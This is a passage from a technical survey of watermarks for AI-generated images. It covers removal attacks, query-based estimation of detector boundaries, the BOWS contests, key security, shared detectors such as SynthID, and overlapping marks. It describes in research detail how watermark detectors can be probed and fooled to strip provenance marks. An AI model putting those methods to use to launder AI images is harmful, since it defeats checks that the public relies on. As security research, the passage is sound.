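| Removal method | Mark undetected | Close to the marked picture | No trace noticed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
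| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Controllable regeneration | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion regeneration | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-frame prediction | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walk of small redrawings | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

The random-walk attack from *Watermarks in the Sand* removed every watermark, as the impossibility theorem predicts for a long enough walk, but more than half the images ended up beyond the limit of 0.35 from their starting versions. That limit is generous, since the average AI edit in Lee and Cho's tests would fall within it.

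The 99% forensic result does not measure how well the networks detect new methods, because each was trained on outputs of the method it had to catch. Ordinary processing also weakens the traces. After JPEG compression, the network for UnMarker caught 70% of outputs at a false-alarm probability of 1%, and 41% at 0.1%. Detectors of AI edits also do worse on processed images. In *Seeing the Edit*, one detector's AUC, a score on which 50 means guessing, fell from 93 to 80 after compression at quality 50 and to 76 after the picture shrank to half its width and height.

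False alarms are also a serious problem when removal is rare. If a platform checked a million ordinary pictures and 1,000 whose watermarks had been removed, a network with these error rates would flag about 10,000 of the ordinary pictures and 990 of the others, so about ten in eleven flagged pictures would be false alarms.

Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that these traces are avoidable under idealised assumptions. A remover could keep a picture's content, redraw all the remaining detail from the distribution of unmarked pictures, and leave nothing for a forensic test to find. Better generators should come closer to this ideal. For now, a forensic network may also flag a picture in which a user only changed the background. When the researchers ran light versions of the same generative processing on harmless pictures, the networks wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them at a default threshold.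 A full AI edit changes a picture much more than those light versions did.

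## Secret keys, detector access and adversarial removal

An attacker can use regeneration without knowing anything about the watermark, but it redraws much of the picture. An attacker who knows how the detector works, or who can query it, can target the watermark directly and may remove it with an invisible change. The capacity formulas don't cover this second attacker, because they assume that the attacker lacks the key and cannot run the detector.

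### Robustness and security

Most later work uses the distinction between robustness and security that Kalker drew in *Considerations on watermarking security* (2001). He defined a robust watermark as a communication channel hidden in a picture, whose capacity falls smoothly as the picture gets worse. Security means that unauthorised people can't access the raw channel to read, write or erase the hidden bits. Someone who can access it doesn't have to degrade the picture, so the smooth curve of payload against distortion is of little help in predicting what that person can do.

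Kalker also objected that people derived their security requirements from copyright protection, usually without saying so. AI image labels face different attackers, including some who want to remove the mark from a fake and others who want to add it to a genuine photograph.

Kerckhoffs' principle, which comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography, is that only the key should have to stay secret. Cao and colleagues point out that if a watermarking scheme depends on hiding its pattern parameters or its embedding process, one leak of the pipeline exposes it to detection, forgery and removal.

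A watermark key is a weaker secret than an encryption key of the same length, because a secret pattern that is nearly right correlates with the mark nearly as well as the true one, whereas an encryption key with one wrong bit produces nonsense. Bas and Furon, in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, therefore measure the *effective key length*, computed from the probability of guessing any key equivalent to the original. If one random key in a million were close enough, the effective length would be about 20 bits, however long the stored key. In the two schemes they studied, security depended on how the marked images were spread within the region the detector accepts, and it did not have to reduce robustness.

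### What a yes-or-no answer gives away

A detector divides all possible pictures into those it accepts as marked and those it doesn't. Someone who can query it learns which side of the boundary each picture lies on, and can trace the boundary with enough queries. Cox and Linnartz pointed out this danger in 1997, and Linnartz and van Dijk analysed it for images in 1998.

Correlation detectors are especially exposed to attackers who can query them. The boundary between detected and undetected images is flat, so for a watermark with N components, N numbers describe it completely. Each picture known to lie on the boundary supplies one equation for those numbers, so the number of detector answers needed grows roughly in proportion to N. For the 1,000 coefficients of the 1997 spread-spectrum scheme, that is on the order of ten thousand answers, whereas guessing a 128-bit key takes about 10³⁸ attempts.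 *Watermarking security part I* (Cayre, Fontaine and Furon, 2005) treats the number of detection attempts as the decisive quantity, which the designer wants to be so large that the attack takes too long. That number would set the minimum effort for an attack, and a flat boundary makes it low.

*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) showed that machine learning research had separately run into the same problem. Fooling a classifier and erasing a watermark both require finding the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. An adversary may want only to move one image across the boundary, or may want to estimate the watermark itself. Estimating it takes many more queries, but then lets the adversary remove the watermark cleanly from any image and forge it on any other. Both are easier when the detector returns a numerical score instead of only yes or no. Curved boundaries give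 the designer limited protection, because some query-based attacks need no prior knowledge of the boundary's shape.

Defences also carry over between watermarking and machine learning. Quiring and colleagues found that combining several classifiers, a technique for hardening machine learning, could block query-based attacks on a watermark. Detectors that keep track of past queries, an idea from watermarking, also protected machine-learning models against theft.

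Using separate keys for the embedder and the detector can prevent forgery but not removal. Cao and colleagues describe how Gaussian Shading++ uses a private signing key, so that even someone who knows the whole embedding process can't forge a mark. But to remove a mark, an attacker needs only the detector's decision boundary, which anyone who can use the detector can probe.

Researchers tested these ideas in a public contest, Break Our Watermarking System (BOWS), from December 2005 to March 2006. Competitors tried to remove an image watermark of unknown design from three pictures while keeping the quality of each at 30 dB or better, and the highest average quality won. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) explain in *How we broke the BOWS watermark* that they worked out the design, mainly by provoking severe false alarms, before seriously attacking it. They identified the transform, the frequency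 band and a quirk that made the detector sensitive to isolated spikes.

The winning score was 39.22 dB. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2008), an account by a losing team, this result depended on access to the detector, and the organisers had at first limited how often anyone could use it. The losing team's attack, which was derived from theory, left two pictures at 34.95 and 34.04 dB. The winners' attack therefore introduced about a third as much squared error as the losing team's.

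In the contest's second phase, another competitor removed the mark at 40 dB by concentrating the change on a few coefficients. The losing team traced this to a design mistake. The contest only required detecting whether a mark was present, but the scheme carried several bits and needed all of them, so damaging one bit was enough. If each of B bits has its own share of the pixels, an adversary who knows the shares can attack a single bit with a change √B times smaller than the whole mark would withstand. A longer payload gradually reduces robustness to noise that is independent of the mark, but an informed adversary can target the weakest bit.

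### Broken Arrows

The second BOWS contest used a zero-bit scheme designed for such opponents, described in *Broken Arrows* (Furon and Bas, 2008). The embedder applies a public wavelet transform, which splits the picture into coarse and fine detail at several scales, and then projects the coefficients onto a small number M of secret directions. The picture becomes a point in a secret M-dimensional space, where the key also defines a set of cones with their tips at the origin. The embedder picks the cone nearest to the point and moves the point as deep into it as the distortion budget allows. The detector reports a mark if an image's point lies in any of the cones.

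The test depends only on the angle between the point and a cone's axis, so raising the picture's contrast doesn't affect it. It also has an exact false-alarm formula. The secret projection makes an unmarked picture equally likely to point in any direction, so the probability of a false alarm is the share of all directions that a cone covers. For a double cone (one that opens both ways along its axis) with half-angle θ, this is

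P = 1 − I(cos²θ; ½, (M − 1)/2),

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard function that gives the share of directions outside the cone. With several cones, the total is at most their number times P.

With 128 dimensions, 50 cones and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, each cone may cover two in every hundred million directions. The formula then gives a half-angle of about 62 degrees. A double cone that wide would cover more than half of all directions in three dimensions, but it covers almost none in 128, because a random direction there is nearly always close to perpendicular to the axis. The embedder can therefore use wide cones that unmarked images hardly ever fall into.

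The geometry also gives the least change that removes the mark. Let a be the marked point's distance along the axis and b its distance from the axis. The shortest way out of the cone has length

a sin θ − b cos θ.

If the secret directions are perpendicular to one another, projecting a change onto them can shorten it but not lengthen it. Moving the point out of its cone therefore requires changing the picture by at least the point's distance to the cone's edge. This minimum damage applies however much computing power the adversary has and whatever they know, including the key.

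In a 1024 by 1024 grey image marked at 42 dB, for example, the mark has a length of about 2,070. If the embedder puts all of it along the axis, and the host contributes 500 across the axis and nothing along it, the smallest change that removes the mark has a length of about 1,600. That is about three quarters of the mark's length, or a change to the picture of about 44 dB. Broken Arrows therefore comes fairly close to the upper limit for a post-hoc mark, where removal requires a change as large as the mark itself. A change at 44 dB is still invisible, though, so the scheme also relies on the adversary not knowing which change to make.

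Furon and Bas tested the scheme on 2,000 images, with marks at 43 dB and a false alarm rate below three in a million, and judged its robustness to ordinary processing promising. In later rounds of the contest, competitors could study many pictures marked under one key, and they found security flaws in the scheme.

### Four levels of knowledge

Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, compared this 2008 scheme with two neural ones, Video Seal and TrustMark. They used 200 photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels, scaled every mark to a PSNR of 42 dB and set the false-alarm probability at one in a million. To make the schemes comparable, they turned the neural ones into zero-bit marks. Their detector measures the angle between the network's outputs and the pattern of the embedded message, instead of rounding the outputs to bits, and applies the same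 cone formula. They measured each attack's distortion relative to the watermarked picture.

*Full knowledge.* The adversary has the entire detector. For Broken Arrows it also has the key, which Gesny and Giboulot concede is unfair to that scheme. Changes of around 60 dB removed the neural marks. At that level the typical change is a quarter of a grey level, which in a stored picture means altering about one pixel value in 15 by one level. Removing every Broken Arrows mark took a change of around 40 dB, ten times as large.

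The 40 dB figure can't be the exact minimum change, since restoring the host also removes the mark and is a smaller change, at 42 dB. The 2008 formula may not be quite optimal for Gesny and Giboulot's implementation, or the figure may be loosely rounded. If the minimum change is between 42 and 44 dB, the gap to the neural marks is still 16 to 18 dB, so removing this mark takes a change six to eight times as large as removing a neural one. The true gap could be wider, because Gesny and Giboulot ran a search for the neural schemes, and a better search might find smaller changes.

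The adversary can't look inside the detector but can query it up to 2,000 times per picture, getting only a yes-or-no answer each time. Broken Arrows resisted this attack better than the neural marks did, by nearly 15 dB. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because the attack works best when the detector's boundary is nearly flat, as it is for Broken Arrows. They attribute the gap to the adversary's first successful pictures, which were already much more distorted for Broken Arrows, since a poor start slows later progress. They suspect that the irregular boundary of a neural detector offers more nearby places to cross it.

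An adversary without access to the detector can use a substitute signal as feedback, such as a measure of picture quality or a model trained to judge whether a picture looks altered. When the attacked picture had to stay within 35 dB of the marked one, Broken Arrows was more secure than Video Seal and TrustMark. With more distortion allowed, Video Seal did better. The attack guided by a trained judge hurt TrustMark most and had no effect on Broken Arrows. Repeated small redrawings hurt Broken Arrows more, because the redrawing model discarded the middle frequencies that held part of its mark. Placing the mark only in the lowest frequencies would help but would cause visible artefacts.

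An attack with no feedback is the ordinary robustness test. Every scheme survived until the attack had lowered the PSNR to about 30 dB or less. Diffusion regeneration was equally effective against all three. The theorem of Zhao and colleagues would suggest this for marks of equal strength, though it would also allow differences between schemes that use different frequencies. Re-encoding by an autoencoder hurt Broken Arrows more than the neural marks. Among standard value edits, only JPEG compression at quality 5 had any effect, and only TrustMark failed to withstand it. Overall, Video Seal did slightly better than Broken Arrows.

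So for equally visible marks, 18 years of progress brought little robustness to regeneration and edits to pixel values, and security got much worse. This conclusion has two caveats. The first is that Gesny and Giboulot left out crops and rotations, arguing that any scheme can add protection by marking an image in patches or realigning it before detection. In *Towards transformation-resilient provenance detection of digital media*, Hayes, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) found that Broken Arrows had to distort pictures heavily to survive crops and rotations, while their neural detector needed only negligible changes. The damage floor remains valid, but like the other limits measured in squared error, it doesn't protect against crops.

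The test's other limit is that every picture had its own key. If a provider marks billions of pictures under one key, attackers can compare many marked pictures, as competitors could in the later BOWS rounds. The test doesn't cover this case.

### Neural detectors without a key

Both neural schemes in the test embedded their marks at 42 dB, yet a change at 60 dB, about an eighth of the size, removed them. A plain correlation detector can't lose a mark well above its threshold this way, because its score changes fastest in the direction of the mark. A neural detector's score must therefore change several times faster in some directions than along the mark. Training doesn't rule out such directions, because it corrects errors only on the pictures and edits it samples, and a picture with a million pixels can change in vastly more ways than training can cover. Random compression or noise almost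 never moves a picture far along these directions, but anyone with the network's weights can compute them, so such a detector can be robust to random edits and still insecure.

A secret key could hide some of these directions but would not remove them. In work on the channel model of neural marks, Gesny and Giboulot therefore treat two weaknesses separately. *Watermarking security* concerns whether an adversary can work out the key from marked pictures, while *adversarial robustness* concerns whether small, deliberately chosen changes can fool the network. Video Seal, Pixel Seal and TrustMark have no key, so they have no watermarking security by this definition.

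Hiding part of the network is a poor substitute for a secret key. If a company publishes everything except the detector's last layer, which is a linear map, someone who can embed messages they choose needs only about as many watermarked images as the detector has internal numbers (768 in Pixel Seal) to recover that layer. Gesny and Giboulot measure security as the number of images an adversary needs divided by the number of internal numbers, and all three schemes score about 1.

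In SNW, their own scheme, the key is a secret rotation of these internal numbers. An adversary may be able to estimate the rotation by studying how the outputs of many marked pictures vary, depending on how the mark uses the available directions. If the message occupies only some of them, the outputs vary more in those directions, which reveals the key. The embedder can even out the variation by filling the unused directions with random numbers, but this leaves less energy for the message.

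Their formula shows how much capacity is lost by hiding the key. In an example with 768 directions, an edit leaves an output whose energy is half signal and half noise. A mark that puts all its energy into 256 of the directions has a capacity of about 192 bits, but an adversary can estimate its key. Filling the other 512 directions takes two thirds of the energy and lowers the capacity to about 94 bits. If the message occupies all 768 directions, the energy is already spread evenly and the capacity is about 283 bits. Under this kind of noise, payload and security don't conflict as long as the message uses every direction.

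SNW's guarantee covers only one statistical method of estimating the key. It doesn't cover changes designed to fool the network, which Gesny and Giboulot leave to research on adversarial examples. SNW therefore has a secret key but no proven minimum for how much an attacker must damage an image to remove the watermark.

Hayes and colleagues trained a zero-bit neural detector together with its watermarks, and could prove for individual pictures that no change below a certain size, measured by squared error, removes the mark. In a test on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked photographs, the detector found every mark and raised no false alarms. Hayes and colleagues treated the network as an approximate secret key and trained it so that marks made for one detector would not register on another. This protects against forgery by outsiders but violates Kerckhoffs' principle, because the network has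 to stay secret.

### Secret directions for seed-based marks

Seed-based marks such as Gaussian Shading and PRC do have keys, which disguise the message but leave it in the signs of the starting noise. In *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue that the key should instead hide the *carrier*, meaning the directions in which the message is stored. A provider has one key and gives each user a message. Anyone able to run the generator backwards can read a user's encrypted message from the signs of a picture's starting noise and reuse it to frame that user, without decrypting it. Gesny and Giboulot's own design, SSB, uses a secret rotation of the starting noise as its key.

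The exposed carrier also makes a mark easier to remove, even when the mark is undetectable. The detector's boundary is publicly known to be zero for each of the 16,384 starting numbers. If a detector tolerates up to 30% wrong signs, random noise in the Gaussian model has to be about 1.4 times as strong as the starting noise to exceed that limit. A change aimed at the boundary can exceed it at about one-eleventh of that strength, a difference of 21 dB.

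An earlier defence applies the same secret rotation to every picture's starting noise, so that an adversary doesn't know where the boundary lies. Its designers proved that an adversary who only sees marked pictures can do no better than add random noise. Lee and Chang (2026), in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, show that this guarantee fails when the detector is public. An adversary who submits a large batch of queries before seeing any answers can reconstruct the rotation, which exposes every picture the provider has marked with it.

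In their experiments at 16,384 dimensions, the reconstructed directions matched the true ones with an average score of 0.87 to 0.99, depending on the detector's error tolerance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random guess about 0.008. The experiment used about 268 million queries, a number that grows with the square of the dimension, and took about 23 hours on five GPUs. The attack would be much slower against a public service. Google's detector receives about a million requests a day, so if a third of them came from the adversary, the same number of queries would take more than 700 days. Lee and Chang reply that batched queries can be spread over many accounts.

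Their own scheme has two secret layers. The embedder draws a random number for each picture and stores it in one half of the starting numbers, using a random-looking code. This number generates a one-time rotation that scrambles the other half, and a permanent secret rotation then mixes the two halves. The detector undoes the permanent rotation, recovers the random number, rebuilds the one-time rotation and uses it to check the other half.

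The protection works because the half that holds the random number tolerates slightly more wrong signs than the other half. At 16,384 dimensions, the proof requires a difference of about 3.7 percentage points. Since the adversary doesn't know the rotations, any damage spreads evenly over both halves, and the less tolerant half almost always fails first. The detector's answers therefore give information only about a rotation that the embedder will never use again.

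Lee and Chang prove that an adversary with realistic computing power, even with many marked pictures and batched detector access, can't do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 times as large as the adversary's change. The factor arises because the adversary may learn how the space is split into halves and put the whole change into one of them. This doubles the change's energy per dimension in that half, but because the adversary doesn't know the orientation, the change still acts as random noise. In classical terms, an adversary who knows everything but the key amounts to an ordinary noise channel with 3 dB more noise.

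Their tests agree with the theorem. They attacked 100 marked pictures by changing the starting noise, which has a length of about 128, by lengths of 8, 10 and 30. Against the zero-bit version, the aimed attack removed 0%, 1% and 8% of the marks, the same as random noise. With a 512-bit payload and the largest change, the aimed attack removed 19% and random noise 17%, a difference well within chance. The zero-bit mark survived JPEG compression at quality 50 in 93% of pictures, and diffusion regeneration removed none of the marks at any of the three strengths they tried. Image quality with and without the mark differed by no more than the variation between runs.

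The guarantee compares an adversary with random noise, but doesn't establish how much noise the mark withstands. It also measures change in the starting noise rather than in the picture a viewer sees. The theorem therefore doesn't limit edits that keep the scene but move the estimated starting noise a long way, as controllable regeneration did with PRC. Lee and Chang didn't test crops or rotations.

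The proof also does not cover an adversary who chooses each query based on earlier answers. Lee and Chang expect that such an adversary could probably recover the permanent rotation with enough queries, and that avoiding this weakness would require a scheme with no permanent rotation. They leave the problem open. For now, they rely on the number of queries needed, which would still grow with the square of the dimension, and on the adversary having to wait for earlier answers before sending later queries. Account limits and deliberate delays therefore slow this adversary more than one who can send every query at once. These measures help only while the detector runs on the provider's own servers, because nobody can limit queries to a leaked copy.

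## Many generators, many marks, no common control

The capacity formulas and the security proofs both assume that one provider holds the key, embeds every mark and runs the detector. No one does all of this for pictures on the web. ChatGPT marked the image of the flooded street, a social network recompressed it, and an editor that may belong to another company redrew it and may have added a second mark. Adobe and Meta also have their own watermarks. The next picture in the feed may come from an open model that someone runs on their own computer without a watermark embedder.

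### One detector for several companies

Companies can restore part of the old assumption by sharing a mark, and several have adopted Google's. In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) presented testers with a detector for images from Google's own AI. A year later, Google named OpenAI, Kakao and the audio company ElevenLabs as adopters, alongside Nvidia, which marks video from its Cosmos models. The number of marked items grew about tenfold that year, according to PPC Land.

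Google then opened the detector to the public. Kohli (2026) announced this on 7 October 2026 in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, although Rijo, following TechCrunch, puts the opening a day earlier. Kitson (2026) reports in *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* that the service is available worldwide in English. It detects marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow, but ElevenLabs is not on the list.

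Companies that share the technology do not automatically read each other's marks. The checker in Google's Gemini app recognises only marks from Google's tools, and the one on OpenAI's website recognises only marks from OpenAI's (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The new portal reads all four companies' marks, but users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account to sign in. Its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector".

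### The price of checking many keys

Without such a shared portal, a web browser would need to run every company's detector to recognise every company's mark. If each detector raises a false alarm on an unmarked picture with probability α, the chance that at least one of K detectors does so is at most K × α, whether or not their errors are independent. With a thousand detectors at one in a million each, the overall false-alarm rate can reach one in a thousand.

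Raising every threshold brings the rate back down. For a correlation detector, whose scores on unmarked pictures follow a bell curve, the marks then need to be only slightly stronger. The last column below shows how much stronger they must be for the detector to still find half of them.

| Keys checked | Overall false alarms, each key at 10⁻⁶ | Threshold for 10⁻⁶ overall (standard deviations) | Extra mark strength |
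|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.75 | none |
| 10 | up to 10⁻⁵ | 5.20 | 0.8 dB |
| 1,000 | up to 10⁻³ | 6.00 | 2.0 dB |
| 1,000,000 | more than half | 7.03 | 3.4 dB |

Neural detectors are harder to adjust because their thresholds can't be calculated from a normal distribution. Gowal and colleagues instead rank a picture's score among the scores of n unmarked calibration pictures. To get the p-value, they count the calibration pictures that score at least as high, add one, and divide by n + 1. The p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁹ per key takes about a billion unmarked pictures. Testing a thousand keys requires that rate to keep the overall rate at 10⁻⁶. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate in Google's published tests, ten companies' detectors together could wrongly flag up to one unmarked picture in a hundred.

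A shared mark avoids the multiplication. The detector tests once for the mark, then reads the source from the payload. Identifying one of K companies takes log₂ K bits, or about 10 bits for a thousand companies.

The payload needs at least ten bits, and ten bits alone have no protection against errors. If an edit flips each bit with a probability of 1%, about one picture in ten decodes to a wrong number, and nearly every wrong number belongs to another company. Repeating each bit five times and taking the majority reduces this to about one picture in 10,000, but requires 50 bits. Gowal and colleagues also consider a statistical test that accepts every payload compatible with the damaged picture. When several fit, the detector can abstain, and the number that fit is often a good sign of how much the picture has been tampered with.

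The larger problem with many separate marks is the computation needed to detect them, which the formulas leave out. Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, note that a browser would have to store every company's detector or send each picture to many online services. They propose a *super watermark*, a short second mark that identifies the provider, so that the browser could run only that provider's detector. The scheme needs a common standard, and the super watermark would have to survive any edit that the providers' own marks survive, because without it the browser wouldn't know which detector to run.

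### Two marks in one picture

In classical theory, marks with independent patterns barely interfere with one another. Two random patterns across the 262,144 pixels of the running example typically have a correlation of 1/512. A second mark at 42 dB therefore leaves the first mark's d′ at about 19, which is why Cox and colleagues could find five marks in one image.

Adding more marks lowers image quality because the squared errors of independent changes add up. Every doubling of the number of marks lowers the PSNR by 3 dB. If the PSNR must stay at or above 42 dB with all the marks in place, each mark has to be weaker.

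| Marks in the picture | PSNR with every mark at full strength | d′ of each mark, all sharing 42 dB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 dB | 19 |
| 2 | 39 dB | 14 |
| 4 | 36 dB | 10 |
| 10 | 32 dB | 6 |

With ten marks sharing the allowance and thresholds set for ten keys, a detector would miss about one mark in five.

Petrov and colleagues tested whether trained watermarks behave this way. They took eight methods, two classical and six neural, and applied every pair in both orders to 1,020 stock images. They counted a mark as read only if every bit was right. For most pairs both messages stayed readable, although the researchers had expected the second mark to overwrite the first. The second mark lost at most a few percentage points of accuracy in nearly all cases, and applying HiDDeN and then TrustMark barely reduced the accuracy of either. However, RoSteALS, a neural method, cut the accuracy of the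 mark beneath it by up to 76%, and SSL, another neural method, lost 58% when HiDDeN was applied second.

Image quality was always worse with two marks, as the theory predicts. To test whether coexistence depended on that extra distortion, Petrov and colleagues weakened the combined marks until the PSNR was about the average of the two methods' own scores. Accuracy dropped noticeably, though for most pairs some first messages remained readable. Even independent marks would show such a drop. Suppose a detector misreads one bit in a thousand of a 100-bit mark, so it reads the whole message correctly in 90% of pictures. If that mark has to share its distortion allowance with an equally strong one, its d′ per bit falls by a factor of √2, the detector misreads about one bit in 70, and it reads the whole message correctly in only 23% of pictures.

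If two marks fit in one picture, a single method should in principle be able to carry both messages. Petrov and colleagues warn against concluding that current methods waste capacity, because adding the second message reduces image quality and robustness. The extra bits are also hard to turn into reliability. TrustMark and SSL together carry 200 bits, but the error-correcting code they used on the pair takes up 100 of those to correct at most 15 errors.

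They suggest a geometric reason for coexistence. A robust method needs marked images far enough apart that an edit won't cause one to be mistaken for another, so it uses only a sparse selection of the images close to the host. Methods designed separately tend to select different ones. In their toy example, the image is a single colour pixel, and two methods each use four nearby values, enough for a 2-bit message, with none in common. Why trained networks should end up with separate selections remains an open question.

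When the same method marked a picture twice, the first message was lost in every case, a much worse result than classical theory would suggest. The two versions of TrustMark also overwrote each other. A network without a key writes every message in the same directions, and its detector can output only one message. But SSL uses something like a key, a secret set of directions, and it failed even with two different sets. The study doesn't explain this. SSL may be easy to disturb, since HiDDeN also damaged it badly.

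This makes a shared mark less attractive than the false-alarm calculation suggests. If ChatGPT and a Google editor both use SynthID, one detector can check for both marks, but the editor's mark may erase the earlier one. If they use unrelated methods, both marks may survive, but checking for them requires more detectors. A super watermark used by every company would have the same weakness as a shared SynthID mark. SynthID was not among the eight methods tested, so we don't know how it behaves when applied twice.

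An editor could avoid the loss by reading the old mark first and embedding a combined record. With 10 bits for the company and one bit for "generated" or "edited" at each step, a record of four steps would take 44 of SynthID-O's 136 bits. But every editor would need access to a detector for the incoming mark and would have to agree to pass its contents on.

The study also tested only two marks at a time, with no AI editing in between. For the flooded street, the edit is probably a greater danger to the first mark than the second mark is. Redrawing the street can destroy a post-hoc mark before the editor adds its own. Adding a second post-hoc mark changes pixels by a few grey levels, which most seed-based marks should easily withstand.

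### Generators that never embed

An image might be able to carry thousands of watermark bits, but it carries none if its generator doesn't embed a mark. An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how this affects someone who checks a picture and finds no mark. Suppose AI made 200 of 1,000 pictures, and half of those 200 come from generators whose marks the detector can read. If the detector still finds 90% of these marks after the usual sharing and recompression, it flags 90 pictures. Of the 910 it doesn't flag, 110, or about 12%, are AI-made.

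Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-made and only half of those carry a watermark. A perfect detector would flag 100 pictures and leave 100 AI-made ones among the 900 unflagged, or 11%. If every generator embedded a mark and the detector found only 90% of them, with no false positives, 20 of the 820 unflagged pictures would be AI-made, or 2.4%. When half the AI pictures have no mark, wider adoption would therefore make an unflagged result much more reliable, while better robustness would barely help.

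Even companies that embed marks leave some images unmarked. Google acknowledges in the portal's FAQ that images made before a company adopted SynthID have no mark. Gowal and colleagues say that a provider can also leave difficult images, such as nearly uniform ones, unmarked to improve the trade-off for the rest. The news site Indicator notes that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format, but a person running a modified copy of an open model can still leave the mark out.

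### A genuine mark on a mostly human picture

The opposite mistake, taking a real photograph for a fake, can happen even when the detector works correctly. Suppose a press photographer uses an AI editor to remove a lamppost from a real photograph, and the editor marks the whole output. The mark's d′ is then 19, the same as if AI had invented the entire scene. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says a positive result means that Google's AI created or edited "all or part" of the file. The score depends on how much of the picture carries the mark, so a reader can't use it to judge how much of the picture AI made.

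If an editor marks only the region it redrew, a correlation detector that adds up the whole picture loses d′ in proportion to the marked share. With a threshold of 6, it would report a mark once the region covers about 31% of the image. A detector that checked the picture block by block could also show where the mark is, but this brings back a classical trade-off, because smaller blocks contain less evidence. At 42 dB, a block of 128 by 128 pixels has a d′ of about 4.8, which is usable. A block of 64 by 64 has only 2.4, and with a threshold of 3 the detector would find 28% of the marked blocks. A detector that filters out the predictable part of the host would do better.

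Trained systems can also locate the marked area. Gowal and colleagues describe WAM, a 2025 watermark whose detector outputs a map of that area, but it carries only 32 bits. Simons recalls that Google once described its detector as highlighting the marked parts of an image. According to Rijo, the public portal highlights marked parts of video and audio but reports only whether a mark is present in still images. A map would not help with the lamppost if the editor marks everything it saves.

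Two marks in one file show that two companies' tools handled the picture, but without a record in the payload, a reader cannot tell which tool came first or what each one did. One bit would be enough to separate "generated" from "edited", so this needs little capacity, but the companies would have to agree on what the bit means, including when an edit is heavy enough to count as a new picture.

### Lost and shared keys

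The formulas also assume that someone still has the key. If a company closes and its keys are lost, its marks remain in millions of pictures, perhaps at full strength, but no one can tell them from faint noise.

A company that stays in business has to keep its old keys and detectors working. Gowal and colleagues explain that nobody can change the marks in published pictures, so each new version of the embedder adds another kind of mark that the company must keep detecting, and the older marks may have weaknesses that later versions fixed. Ten companies with five versions each would need 50 detectors, and the false-alarm allowance would have to cover them all.

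If several companies shared one secret key for both embedding and detecting, any of them could add a mark in another's name, and a single leak would expose every picture they had marked. Even without a shared key, a shared method concentrates the risk, since an attack that removes SynthID from Google's pictures may well work on its partners' pictures too.

When Google offers watermarking as a service, customers can see a picture before and after embedding, which makes the scheme much easier to study. Gowal and colleagues expect watermarks to be particularly easy to remove if a company publishes its models, so forgery becomes the main concern. In that case, they recommend deriving payloads from private keys.

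They also suggest that a company store a fingerprint, a short numerical summary, of every picture it generates, and accept a mark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint. A forger who added the right payload to a genuine photograph would then fail the fingerprint test. But storage costs and accidental matches both grow with the number of pictures, so the company would have to delete fingerprints after a while, leaving the mark as the only evidence for older pictures.
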